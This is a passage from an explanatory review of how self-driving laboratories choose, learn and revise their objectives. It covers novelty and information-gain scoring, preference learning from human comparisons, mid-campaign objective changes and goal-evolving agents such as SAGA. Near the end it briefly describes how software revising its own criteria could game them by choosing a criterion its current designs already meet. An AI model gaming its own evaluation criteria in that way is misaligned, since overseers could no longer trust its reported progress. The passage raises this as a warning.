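The robot then optimized towards simulated spectra of chosen shapes, with the fitness

F = α + kβ,

where α is the similarity to the target spectrum and β is the local sparseness, the average distance from a recipe to its nearest tested neighbours. In simulation, the search often got stuck on a local maximum with k at 0 or 50, found the best match efficiently at 100, and wasted experiments on empty regions at 200 or more. Like any weight, k depends on the units of the two terms.

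For nanorods, five rounds totalling 115 reactions raised the share of rods from 57% to 95%. For octahedra, the sparseness term helped find three well-separated recipes with spectra close to the target. Microscopy showed that one gave octahedra, one octahedra with hollowed faces and one smooth polyhedra. Because these different shapes had similar spectra, the assumption that linked spectra to shapes was useful but incomplete. A search for new spectra alone would not have favoured keeping all three recipes.

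### When noise and artefacts look informative

Noise is unpredictable, so a rule that measures wherever readings are hard to predict can end up measuring noise. The information that a reading gives about the true value of a property at that condition is

EIG = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/s²),

where σ is the uncertainty in the true value and s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
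|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the true value, σ | 3 | 1 |
| Measurement noise, s | 1 | 6 |
| Expected spread of the next reading | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Expected information gain | 1.66 bits | 0.02 bits |

The reading at B is harder to predict, but it would add almost no information. The formula accounts for this only if the software has the right value of s. If the software assumes that s is 1 everywhere, it treats scatter in the readings around B as rapid change in the property. The surrogate then stays uncertain about the conditions between those readings, so the robot keeps returning to that area. One remedy is a surrogate that allows the noise level to vary from one measurement to another, as in *Autonomous materials discovery driven by Gaussian process regression with inhomogeneous measurement noise* (Noack, Doerk and colleagues, 2020).

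Carbone and colleagues warn that their score has the same weakness. If a spectrum has 500 points, each with a noise of 0.02, two repeats of the same sample differ by about 0.63 in Euclidean distance. A new peak that adds 0.1 at 20 of those points contributes only 0.45. The score would therefore rank a noisy region where nothing changes above a quiet region with a new phase.

A novelty score is especially vulnerable to artefacts, because a bubble or a dirty flow cell can produce a spectrum unlike any earlier one. In a scheme like Glasgow's, a false peak in an empty class would have no competitor and could become a parent for new recipes. Jiang and colleagues ran one standard reaction in every batch to check the equipment, which can reveal a persistent fault but may miss a single bubble. An anomaly detector might also flag a blank spectrum. In 375 nanoparticle experiments at Brookhaven, one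 region gave no absorbance, but Carbone's score for it was only 0.01 out of 1 because neighbouring samples were equally blank. A single bubble in a steady region would still score highly, and each normal reading nearby would increase the contrast.

Information gain also assumes that one of the explanations is true. Suppose the reaction in the earlier example stalled at 80% because a fifth of the starting material was an inert impurity. Fresh catalyst would then change nothing, and the three-hour run would again give 80%, which is three standard deviations from the 95% expected for a dead catalyst and seven from the 45% expected for a decomposing product. The calculated odds would therefore be about 485 million to one for the dead catalyst. The entropy would fall almost to zero, so the experiment would look like a complete success even though both explanations are wrong. Checking whether any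 explanation predicts the reading well would expose the problem.

Xu and colleagues point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a change in signal can come from the sample, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement itself. They also derive conditions under which no feasible experiment can distinguish between two mechanisms. Every feasible experiment then has zero expected information gain about which mechanism is correct, and the laboratory needs a different instrument or a new kind of intervention to tell them apart.

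### Does learning first slow the search?

Researchers can combine information with performance by learning first and optimizing later, as CAMEO does, or by adding the two into one score, as in the Glasgow fitness. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes a broader utility that covers gains in prediction, causal understanding, explanation and novelty, as well as cost and risk. Adding such terms brings back the problem of choosing weights, and few chemists could say how many percentage points of yield one bit of information is worth. A filter that returns only the best condition avoids this problem, because the software then chooses experiments only for their information about where the optimum lies.

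The evidence suggests that gathering information speeds up the search when the information concerns something that controls the property, and when enough experiments remain to use it. Phase maps met both conditions in the CAMEO campaign. MeanBAX's early lead over InfoBAX shows that seeking information is a disadvantage when few experiments are available. Chitturi and colleagues recommend MeanBAX for slow manual work and InfoBAX for highly automated laboratories. Most of these comparisons are simulations or replays. None of these studies ran matched live campaigns with and without an information objective, so the size of the benefit in a working laboratory is uncertain.

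### From stable dyes to a reason for their stability

Angello, Friday and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop transfer enables artificial intelligence to yield chemical knowledge*, started with an ordinary objective and changed the question once progress stopped. They wanted light-absorbing molecules that survive sunlight, and maximized

photostability = spectral overlap × T₈₀,

where spectral overlap measures how well the molecule's absorption matches sunlight and T₈₀ is the time until its absorption falls to 80% of the initial value. Out of 2,200 possible molecules they made 30 in five rounds. They chose the first round for diversity, and later batches ranged from safe bets to exploratory choices. The average of the five best molecules rose by more than 500% and then levelled off.

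After each round, the team also fitted simple models that predicted T₈₀ from 114 calculated properties. Using these models, they found that molecules with many triplet states, a type of excited state, at energies around 4 electronvolts tended to fade quickly. Chemists had usually tried to explain photostability by the energy of a molecule's lowest triplet state, which is much lower.

With 30 molecules and thousands of possible models, some good fits will arise by chance. Angello and colleagues therefore used their best model to pick seven molecules that should have high photostability and seven that should have low photostability, with the same average spectral overlap in both groups. The measured photostability averaged 165 for the first group and 97 for the second (P = 0.026). One molecule in the second group was surprisingly photostable. It contained a quinone, a structure common in compounds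 that deactivate triplet states, and the first 30 molecules had included nothing similar.

The explanation implied that a different solvent might help, a change the optimizer could not have made because every test had used chlorobenzene. Chlorobenzene has a triplet energy of 4.1 electronvolts, so it could be passing energy to the molecules' high triplet states. The photostability scores of three molecules were 90–150% higher in toluene than in chlorobenzene, and a further 10–100% higher in decane. The change from toluene to decane is the better test of the mechanism, because decane's triplet energy, above 7 electronvolts, is too high for this transfer. Toluene's triplet energy is similar to chlorobenzene's, and toluene is also more chemically stable. The improvements were larger for molecules with more high-energy triplet states, as expected if the explanation is correct.

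Adding a separate triplet-deactivating compound to the chlorobenzene improved photostability by 20%. Attaching one directly to the best molecule made its photostability 75% worse, which the team attributes to a second energy transfer. This explanation fits the theory, but the team proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

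## Learning what researchers prefer

A microscopist can often tell at a glance which of two spectra deserves a closer look, but can't write a formula for that choice. Weights, limits and filters all need such a formula. In preference learning, the researcher compares results instead, and software infers a score that would explain the choices. *DT-PBO* (2025) notes that people find comparisons easy to give. *Jeweler-in-the-loop*, by Katz, Yang and colleagues (2026), applies preference learning to the colour of alloys, where the customer's taste is the only standard.

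### From choices to a score

The model assumes that every result y has a utility g(y), a hidden score that the researcher's choices reflect with some error. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, use the probit model, in which the probability of choosing the first of two results is

P = Φ((g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / (√2 × λ)).

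A larger λ means more errors. With λ = 0.5, a person picks the better of two results 92% of the time when the results' utilities differ by 1. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g(y₁) − g(y₂)))), and behaves similarly.

Suppose a researcher compares films A and B. Before the researcher answers, the software assigns each film an expected utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and treats the two utilities as unrelated. With λ = 0.5, the estimates change as follows.

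| Answers so far | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A | 0.50 | −0.50 | 80% |
| A, then A again | 0.63 | −0.63 | 87% |
| A, then B | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A second vote for A adds little because the model already predicted it, while a vote for B cancels the first vote. Votes also affect the estimates for similar films. If film C's utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and 0 with B's, the first vote for A raises C's estimated utility to 0.40.

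A comparison provides much less information than a measurement. After one vote, the standard deviation of A's utility is still 0.86, whereas a direct reading with a noise variance of 0.01 would have reduced it to 0.10. The vote shows that A is probably better than B, but both could be poor. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) points out that acquisition functions have to allow for this uncertainty, which stays high even at conditions that people have already compared.

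### Questions for people, experiments for the laboratory

Preferential Bayesian optimization applies this model directly to the experimental conditions. The software picks two conditions, the laboratory runs both, and a person chooses between the results. According to *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), simply adapting expected improvement to these comparisons, called duels, can keep the search too close to conditions that already look good. The paper's method instead models the outcomes of whole duels so that the software can choose the most informative ones.

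Lin and colleagues object that people then have to wait for experiments before they can answer anything. Their method separates the two jobs:

1. The laboratory runs a first batch, and one surrogate learns to predict the measured properties from the conditions.
2. A person compares pairs of results, one after another. These can be hypothetical results that the first surrogate considers achievable. A second surrogate learns the utility of each combination of properties.
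3. The software chooses the next batch of experiments by expected improvement in utility, allowing for the uncertainty of both surrogates.
4. After the last batch, the person picks a favourite from the real results.

This is predict-then-score with a learned formula. The formula can express preferences that a weighted sum can't, such as one for a material that is neither too stiff nor too flexible.

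To choose a question, the software looks for the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option:

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))].

Suppose results X, Y and Z have expected utilities of 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and the difference in utility between any two has a standard deviation of 1. Comparing X with Y scores 1.35, while comparing X with Z scores 1.01. Under this rule, the person therefore spends their time comparing close contenders for first place.

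Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated design problems, including car safety, with artificial judges who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With 75 questions in three sessions, it beat preferential Bayesian optimization and a search for the whole Pareto front, and came closest to the performance of a search that knew the true utility. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch worked about as well, so a laboratory might need only one session with its expert. That result depends on the judges' preferences staying fixed, as they did in the simulation.

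Small errors in a learned utility can also affect which result the search returns. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* notes that searches guided by a learned utility can return a result that a nearby one dominates. For example, if the model has learned that cost hardly matters, the search may miss a slightly cheaper recipe that is otherwise equally good.

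### The Optometrist algorithm

In *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017) used human choices to tune C-2U, a machine at the company Tri Alpha Energy that held hot plasma in a magnetic field for a few milliseconds per shot. They had no single metric they trusted, because physicists had not agreed on a complete measure of plasma quality and nobody fully knew which settings were safe. An optimizer that pursued one number could have damaged the machine and set work back by weeks or months.

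The Optometrist algorithm is named after the eye test in which a patient chooses between two lenses. It works as follows:

1. At the start of the day, the team repeats a few recent shots, and an expert picks the best as the reference.
2. The software changes many settings at once by random relative amounts. The team had condensed the machine's controls into fewer than 30 combined settings, and usually varied about 20.
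3. The machine fires a shot with the new settings, and the expert compares it with the reference on a panel of measurements.
4. The new shot becomes the reference if the expert rates it better or "about the same", which means that a repeat would have a 50% chance of being as good.
5. The software takes larger steps after a success and smaller ones otherwise, aiming for about one success in three.

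The algorithm uses each of the expert's choices only to set where the next random step starts. It has no surrogate model and doesn't estimate a utility. Accepting shots that are about as good as the current one helps the search leave a local maximum, and the expert can reject an excellent plasma if its settings might harm the machine.

Shots came about every eight minutes and each took several minutes to analyse, so the team loaded a tree of 512 possible shots in advance. The expert's answers determined the path through it.

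The search took 150 shots over seven days. The operators first favoured stable plasmas, then noticed brief rises in total energy and began to favour those. One shot reached an ion temperature of 680 electronvolts, compared with 370 in a typical shot, and the plasma gained energy faster than it lost it for the first time in the machine's history. This was net heating of the plasma, not a net output of fusion power. Two repeats three days later also showed rising energy.

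The size of the improvement is less clear. The abstract reports a cut of more than 50% in the energy loss rate, but the figures in the text show a fall from about 1,250 per second to 1,000 or less, which is at least 20%, and a halving of one component, heat conduction by electrons. Baltz and colleagues didn't run a matching campaign with another search method, so it is also uncertain how much the human choices contributed. But the discovery doesn't rest on the operators' opinion, because temperature and energy are physical measurements.

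### Votes at the microscope

Microscopists have a similar problem when each point on a sample gives a whole spectrum. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) proposes that software control the microscope at the instrument's speed while a person watches and corrects it at human speed.

In *A dynamic Bayesian optimized active recommender system* (2023), Biswas, Liu and colleagues let an operator rate each spectrum 0, 1 or 2. The software averages the approved spectra into a target, weighting them by rating and by the operator's preference between the old target and the new spectrum. For example, if the first spectrum is rated 1, the second is rated 2, and the operator has no preference, the second makes up two thirds of the target. The objective is similarity to this target plus a bonus for the rating. Once the operator is satisfied, the target stays fixed and the software continues alone.

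They used this system on a film of lead titanate, a ferroelectric material, whose built-in electric polarization can be reversed by a voltage. The operator voted for symmetric hysteresis loops, which trace the film's response as the voltage rises and falls. The live run took less than 30 minutes, compared with 15–24 hours for measuring every point. The loops' symmetry was only weakly related to the pattern visible on the surface, and the team suggests that defects below the surface affect it more.

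An operator who votes only at the beginning can't respond to an unusual spectrum that appears later. In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026) therefore continue the voting during the experiment but use a Bradley–Terry model to cast most of the votes. For each new spectrum, the software finds the most similar earlier one and votes as if the two were the same. A person periodically reviews these votes and reverses the wrong ones. The model judged familiar patterns accurately, but people still had to train it to rate new ones highly, as expected for a method that treats a new pattern as a copy of an old one until someone corrects it.

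Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Objectives*, found that whether the method works can depend on how the question is worded. They tested it on stored lead titanate data, using the area of the hysteresis loop as the known answer. The rank correlation between the learned utility and the true areas stayed near 0.1 when the judge had to pick a winner every time, but rose to about 0.8 after 20 further turns when the judge could also answer "equal". Without ties, the software concentrated its measurements where the signal was poor. A forced choice between two uninformative loops is nearly random, but the model treats it as a real preference. Letting judges state their confidence didn't help much unless they could also declare a tie.

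An expert then used the method on another ferroelectric to find walls where the polarization reverses by 180°. This took 43 measurements and 63 comparisons, of which 56% were ties. The existing formula assigned misleading intermediate angles where two kinds of wall cross, while the learned utility correctly rated those crossings highly. The trained model also found 180° walls in a different part of the sample without new comparisons from the expert. In a live run on bismuth ferrite, 23 measurements were enough to produce a utility map that looked much like the map of the film's electromechanical response. These are good tests of whether software can learn an expert's existing criterion, but they provide less evidence about whether that criterion is useful.

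Judges can also compare more than two results at once. Deneault, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Bayesian optimization improves the efficiency of printing objects with subjective qualities*, had 3D printers make three objects per turn and send photographs to the phone of an observer, who ranked them. Each ranking gives three pairwise preferences. In simulations, offering more than three options brought only minor gains, and ranking them would have been harder for the observer. The observer looked for slender or bulbous vases in some campaigns and for smooth, well-formed cones in others. Repeated campaigns quickly found good settings.

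### Searching over the problem itself

Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, go a step further and let the software choose which optimization problem to solve. They argue that experts often discover late in a campaign that they have been searching for the wrong material. In their method, a formulation is a set of coefficients, β, that states the balance between the properties. A constraint enters as another property, which has utility only within the permitted range. The search works as follows:

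1. Experts estimate the best achievable value of each property on its own. These extremes define a line for two properties, or a flat surface for more.
2. Each β marks a point on that surface. With two properties, (0.5, 0.5) is the midpoint between the extremes.
3. To solve a formulation, the software starts at its point and moves in a fixed direction towards better values until no alloy can go further. The last alloy is the solution.
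4. A utility function rates that alloy.
5. A Gaussian process predicts the utility of unsolved formulations from their distance to solved ones, and expected improvement picks the next.

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coefficients, so (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.4 apart. With three or more properties, some formulations have no solution. A classifier learns to recognize these, although it missed many of them early on.

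The case study looked for a turbine-blade alloy of molybdenum, niobium, titanium, vanadium and tungsten, using calculated properties instead of experiments. The utility was

U = 1.5u_ductility + 1.3u_strength + u_density + u_solidification.

Each u is a curve based on expert opinion. The strength curve, for example, reaches 99% of its maximum at 200 megapascals, because extra strength brings little benefit beyond that. Starting from 40 known alloys, the software ran 30 simulated campaigns of 40 iterations each, and most of the improvement came early. The best alloy had a strength of 206.6 megapascals, just past the point where the curve levels off, which allowed better ductility and density.

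No person made a choice during these campaigns. Khatamsaz and colleagues propose asking a designer to compare pairs of alloys and scoring each formulation by how many comparisons its alloy wins, but they tested only the fixed formula above. The case study therefore still needed weights and curves, but in the utility function instead of the objective. They also acknowledge that if a person votes, the votes could rate the alloys directly, and the software could search the alloys instead of the formulations. The method would then be much like ordinary preferential optimization. The more useful part of the proposal may be that the designer can re-rate stored alloys when preferences change, without starting again.

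### Where human judgement fails

In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), a preference model predicted 96% of the choices made by simulated judges but only about 80% of those made by human experts. The experts may have been inconsistent, or they may have considered something besides the four properties given to the model. Asking them some questions twice would help to distinguish these explanations, because an expert who consistently considered something else would give the same answer both times.

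Some preferences are inconsistent in a way that no utility function can represent. A chemist might prefer A to B for its yield, B to C for its purity and C to A for its cost, a cycle that no single score can reproduce. The ranking method of Deneault and colleagues assumes that such cycles don't exist, and an observer who has to rank three objects can't report one.

Fatigue limits how many questions a researcher can practically answer. Comparing every pair among 50 results would take 1,225 answers. Bulanadi and colleagues ask three questions per turn by default, so 50 turns take 150 answers. The artificial judges used by Lin and colleagues were as accurate on the last question as on the first, but a person would probably be less accurate by the end of a long session. Repeating a few early pairs near the end would show whether the answers had become less reliable.

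Preferences also depend on what the judge has seen. *PATHFINDER* (2026) notes that an operator's idea of an interesting object can change with new data or a colleague's advice. A model with one fixed utility will then average old and new preferences, even if the operator has abandoned the old ones.

Comparing each result only with the latest reference can also let quality slip unnoticed. If an operator accepts ten shots in a row as "about the same" and each is 2% worse than the last, the final shot is 18% worse than the original reference. Baltz and colleagues had some protection against this because they repeated the best recent shots at the start of each day.

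A measurement that would make a formula score samples wrongly can also mislead people judging them. A chemist who compared only absorption spectra in the silver nanoparticle campaign would probably have approved the sample in which just 30% of the particles were triangles. Asking more chemists wouldn't help if they all saw the same spectra, but showing them an electron microscope image would. Similarly, the photographs of printed cones can show a smooth surface but not a weak bond between the layers inside.

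## Changing the objective while a campaign is running

Most laboratories write a formula to choose between results, though people can choose without one. Sometimes a laboratory finds out after weeks of experiments that its formula favors the wrong results. It then has to decide whether to finish the campaign as planned or change the formula partway through.

Few teams have published both what they changed and why, perhaps partly because changes are rare. Biswas and colleagues write that researchers fix the target beforehand in nearly all such experiments and generally stay out of the loop once sampling starts. The most detailed account comes from Boston University's campaign on 3D-printed shells. The campaign lasted nearly two years, according to *Discovering tough and impact-resistant structures using a self-driving lab* (Snapp, 2024), and the team revised almost every part of it in that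 time.

### The Boston efficiency score

A helmet or a crumple zone has to absorb energy without passing on a stress that damages what it protects. Snapp and colleagues therefore scored each shell by its energy-absorbing efficiency at a threshold stress σₜ:

K(σₜ) = (1/σₜ) ∫ σ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to εₜ.

Here ε is the strain (the fraction by which the shell has been shortened), σ(ε) is the stress at that strain, and εₜ is the strain at which the stress first passes the threshold. An ideal absorber would hold the stress at the threshold until it was completely flat, which gives K = 1. A plain cylinder of soft polyurethane reached a K of only 39.8% because it weakened soon after it began to give way.

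The robot could vary 11 shape parameters. Three of them (height, wall thickness and average perimeter) describe a plain cylinder. Four others change the outline at the top and bottom, one sets the taper and three set the twist. With 13 values for each parameter there would be 1.8 trillion shapes, and the team also used seven plastics. Simulations couldn't predict the crushing accurately enough, so the laboratory printed and crushed 25,387 shells.

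### One threshold for every shell

Before experiment 4,829, the software chose experiments by their efficiency at one fixed threshold. The team noticed that a shell could score badly for several reasons, which the score didn't distinguish.

The table uses three invented shells and a threshold of 1 megapascal to illustrate the problem. In each, the stress rises steadily over the first 10% of the compression and shoots up at 70%, when the shell is nearly flat. In between, it stays level in A and B but drops to a quarter of its peak in C.

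| | Efficiency at 1 MPa | Best efficiency at any threshold | Threshold where the best occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, level at 0.4 MPa | 26% | 65% | 0.4 MPa |
| B, level at 2 MPa | 2.5% | 65% | 2 MPa |
| C, peaks at 1 MPa, then weakens | 20% | 20% | 1 MPa |

A and B have the same curve, except that B is five times as strong. B gets the worst score because it passes the threshold almost at once. A surrogate trained on the first column would therefore steer the search away from B, even though making it from a softer plastic might be enough to fix it, whereas C needs a different shape.

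The team began to record each shell's best efficiency at any threshold and the threshold at which it occurred. The software used predict-then-score, and one version of the score rewarded a design for beating the best efficiency seen so far at that design's predicted threshold. Soon after the change, the highest efficiency in the campaign rose from 45% to 55%.

Both percentages use the new measure. A shell's best efficiency cannot be lower than its efficiency at a fixed threshold, so switching measures raises most scores even if the shells are no better. Comparing an old score with a new one would have exaggerated the progress.

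The new measure is also easier for a designer to score well on. Shell B may be efficient at 2 megapascals, but it is no use for protecting a device that breaks at 1. The record shell was most efficient at a threshold of 1.16 megapascals and balsa at 6.47, so the two would suit different jobs. Recording the threshold along with the efficiency keeps this information. Snapp reports designs that beat all earlier synthetic structures over thresholds from 100 pascals to 10 megapascals, which is more useful to an engineer than a single record.

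### What caused each rise

Snapp and colleagues highlight two later interventions, neither of which changed the objective.

| Around experiment | What the team changed | Reason | Highest efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | The objective: best efficiency and its threshold, instead of efficiency at one threshold | Low scores had several causes | 45% to 55% |
| 15,678 | The handling: stiff plastic shells cooled before the robot removed them | Shells had the right mass but the wrong height | 60% to 68% |
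| 17,730 | The model: trained only on results near the best shell | Predictions for the best shells were too low | 70.6% to 75.2% |

A rise after a change doesn't prove that the change caused it. The highest result so far can only go up, and it would have gone up eventually without any intervention. If new records arrived at random, once per 1,000 experiments on average, there would be a 78% chance of at least one in the 1,500 experiments after any change, even one that had no effect. Snapp and colleagues attribute some of the large jumps to luck.

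Other changes overlapped with these three. The team added plastics and new kinds of twist, sampled candidate designs more finely, and used 23 different rules for choosing experiments. The earliest rules were based on the total energy absorbed, the energy per gram or a simulated impact. They account for about 1,800 valid experiments, compared with 249 for efficiency at a fixed threshold. So for much of the early campaign, the software wasn't optimizing efficiency. Some of the rise to 55% may have come from starting to optimize efficiency, the quantity on the graph.

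Evidence besides timing supports the other two changes. The mass and height readings had already suggested that the robot was bending warm shells. For the change of model, Snapp and Brown plot predictions against measurements. The predictions of a model trained on all 13,250 valid results levelled off at an efficiency of about 70%, so it couldn't identify a better design. Training on the 4,060 results near the top improved the predictions there, while training on only 410 made them worse. The size of the last rise is less certain because it compares single readings, and the record design averaged 73.1% when repeated.

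Xu and colleagues write in their review of embodied AI that a study claiming an intervention had an effect must show a control arm. In Boston, the software could have assigned each new experiment at random to the old objective or the new one. The two surrogates would have started from the same data, and each would then have learned only from its own arm's experiments. After 500 experiments, or about ten days, the team could have repeated the best shells from each arm and compared them on a measure agreed beforehand.

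Snapp and colleagues say that they didn't design the study to measure how much a self-driving laboratory speeds up research. They also say that fixed rules for human involvement would have kept people from responding creatively to unexpected problems. That priority is sensible for a team that wants a tougher shell, but it means nobody knows how much of the 10-point rise came from the new objective.

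### What to monitor

Snapp and Brown drew on the Boston experience to write a guide for people who run such campaigns. It lists six settings that researchers can adjust at any time: the range of conditions, the objective, the surrogate, the acquisition function, the method for finding its maximum, and the data used to train the model. Four plots help them decide which to adjust.

| Plot | Warning sign | Setting to reconsider |
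|---|---|---|
| Score against each condition | The best results lie at the edge of the range | Range of conditions |
| Predicted against measured score | Wide scatter, or predictions that level off at the top | Surrogate, its training data, or the balance of exploration |
| Score against distance from the newest experiment | The search stays too close to old results or strays too far, or close neighbours score very differently | Acquisition function or surrogate |
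| Two properties against each other | Very different materials share the same score | Objective |

For the last plot, the guide recommends a second property that is related to the score but doesn't determine it. In a search for tough materials, stiffness would separate flexible samples from stiff, brittle ones with the same toughness. In the three-shell example, a plot of efficiency against strength would have separated B from C.

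It makes sense to check the other three plots before rewriting the objective, because a narrow range or a poor model can also stall a campaign, and fixing either leaves all the old scores valid. Meanwhile, the laboratory can keep running because nobody has to approve each experiment.

An objective can also become wrong during a campaign. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues discuss proxies, quick measurements that stand in for slow ones. A proxy relies on a correlation found in known materials, and the correlation may fail as the search moves into new ones. They conclude that laboratories have to keep checking the correlation with new data. A team that measures the slow property on a few samples every week would have a documented reason to revise the objective if the two measurements began to diverge.

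### Two revisions with a language-model agent

*La Agente Óptima* describes two more changes to the scoring in physical campaigns. In the first, a robot mixed ethanol and a detergent in water to find a liquid whose droplets meet a surface at 65°. The agent's program gave every failed run a score of 180°, the worst possible angle.

One failed run was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robot couldn't make from its stock solutions. The run was scored 180°, and the optimizer's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. The operator approved a corrected range, and the search moved to mixtures with 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. Two runs failed there because a lamp had shifted and the software could no longer find the droplet's outline. They were also scored 180°, so the surrogate predicted poor results in a promising region.

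When the agent reviewed the results, it identified the scoring rule as the problem. It proposed treating a failed reading as missing and retrying it up to twice. The operator agreed, and a new campaign started from the 18 valid results without repeating any of them. It reached 68.1°, and one last experiment chosen by the agent reached 67.8°. The reason for the change is convincing, but the benefit is hard to measure, because the new campaign had only five experiments and none of them failed, so the new rule never applied.

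The second change replaced a combined score for yield and greenness with yield alone. *La Agente Óptima* records exactly what happened to the data but gives no reason for the switch, so a reader can't tell whether the operator had found a fault in the green score, lost interest in it or wanted a higher number.

A few other teams have explained why they changed an objective mid-campaign. Walker's group relaxed a limit on its fullerene reaction because none of 100 mixtures had met it. The fusion team at Tri Alpha Energy started to favour rising plasma energy after its operators noticed brief rises. These cases are few and none had a control arm, so there is little evidence on how often revising an objective improves results.

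### How to revise an objective

These accounts suggest a procedure that costs little compared with the experiments:

1. Keep the raw signal from every experiment, not just its score. The Boston software could calculate a shell's efficiency at 1,400 thresholds because it had the whole force curve.
2. Record the date, the experiment number, both formulas, the reason for the change and the results that people had already seen.
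3. Recompute every old score with the new formula. If the formula needs a property that nobody measured, measure stored samples or leave the score missing.
4. Refit the surrogate from the beginning, including its noise level and scaling, and recalculate the best score so far.
5. Test the new objective on fresh experiments before relying on it.

Recomputing is easiest with predict-then-score, because only the formula changes.

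Skipping step 3 can badly mislead the optimizer. This could have happened in the yield campaign if the agent had kept the old combined scores and scored only the new experiments by yield.

| | Yield | Score in the mixed record | Correct new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old experiment, most frugal | 15.2% | 0.22 | 0.152 |
| Old experiment, best yield | 48.5% | 0.54 | 0.485 |
| New experiment | 52% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

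The new experiment has the highest yield but would rank second, because the old scores all include credit for greenness and are therefore too high. The credit raises the greener reaction's score proportionally more than the higher-yielding one's. If the robot repeated the old best reaction and got the same yield, the score would fall from 0.54 to 0.485, and the surrogate would treat the difference as noise.

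The choice of the next experiment would also be worse. Consider a candidate with a predicted yield of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Its expected improvement is 3.5 points over the true best yield of 48.5%, but only about 0.2 points over the false best of 54%, so software using the false best would probably test something else. The agent avoided these problems by starting a new campaign with the 20 old yields as its data.

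Even with correct scores, the data may lack experiments that the old objective discouraged. The green score favoured short reactions, and four of the 14 experiments that the optimizer chose under it lasted 2 minutes, the minimum. Their yields were between 11% and 16%. They helped rule out very short reactions, but an optimizer maximizing only yield might have tested other conditions in some of them.

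For step 5, the most informative conditions are pairs that the old and new formulas rank in opposite orders. The laboratory can remake both samples in each pair and compare them using a measurement from outside the loop, such as a microscope image or a test in a working device. If the new formula picks the better sample in at least nine out of ten pairs, luck is an unlikely explanation, since random choice would do that well only about 1% of the time.

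### Choosing a target after seeing the results

Keeping a bad objective wastes experiments, but correcting it gives researchers a chance to pick, even unintentionally, a formula that makes their existing results look good. Suppose a campaign has made no real progress, and the team considers ten reasonable formulas, each with a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck. If the formulas are independent, the chance that at least one shows an improvement is 40%. Real formulas usually overlap, which lowers that chance, but if the team reports only its favourite, readers can't judge how likely the improvement is to be luck.

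The Boston change holds up well by this standard. The team changed the score because of a defect that didn't depend on which shell was winning. The record shell came about 16,500 experiments after the change, so the team can't have picked the measure to favour it. A revision near the end of a campaign, followed by a claim based on data collected before it, deserves much more suspicion. Reporting the main results under both formulas would show readers how much the results depend on the choice of formula.

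Changing the rules for which readings count can have the same effect as changing the formula. In the yield campaign, the software rejected any reading whose product peak was wider than 0.2 units on the instrument's scale. One condition failed this check twice, with apparent yields of 27.0% and 25.7%. The agent advised against a third automatic attempt, but the operator asked for one, and it passed with a yield of 45.1%. The operator later allowed up to three retries for every condition.

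The limit on peak width existed before these readings and doesn't depend on yield, so nobody accepted the third reading just because it was high. But if people retry only the disappointing readings and stop at the first good one, scores will drift upwards. Repeating a condition after it passes is a simple safeguard, and the agent recommended repeating this condition.

### Agents that write their own objectives

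Some recent systems hand the revision itself to language models. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the task as two nested searches. Let λ stand for the scoring criterion, including its weights, and let x be a candidate design. The inner search looks for the design x*(λ) with the highest score Ψ(x, λ). The outer search then changes λ to raise

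Φ(λ, x*(λ)),

where Φ is a separate evaluation, such as an experiment or a broader scientific goal.

Φ must stay separate from Ψ. If the outer search could judge its progress by Ψ, the easiest way to succeed would be to choose a criterion that the current designs already satisfy. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that letting software revise its own criteria creates auditing and safety problems that go beyond optimization.

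*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a system, SAGA. After each round of computer-aided design, one agent analyses the results, another proposes new objectives and a third writes code to score designs against them. An optimizer then searches for better designs. Scientists can help with the analysis and the planning, comment on the analysis only, or leave everything to the agents.

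In one task, SAGA designed antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. Its initial objectives were high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity and a ban on known structures. When these objectives stayed fixed, the optimizer increased activity but produced molecules that looked much less like usable drugs. When the agents could revise the objectives, they found that drug-likeness was falling as activity rose, and that many top molecules contained groups the body breaks down quickly. They added scores for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and the later molecules were better balanced.

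Part of that improvement was built in, because drug-likeness was also one of the five measures Du and colleagues used to judge the result. The laboratory tests were more independent. Chemists made 28 of the molecules, and four cut bacterial growth by more than 80% when combined with a compound that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. All 28 came from the version with changing objectives, so these tests can't show whether fixed objectives would have done worse.

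A second task provides a better test of an objective. SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind a protein that some cancer drugs target, and three bound it in the laboratory. The agents' combined score separated binders from non-binders (P = 0.03), while none of the individual computer predictions did. The agents had settled on the score before anyone measured the binding, so they couldn't have fitted it to the results.

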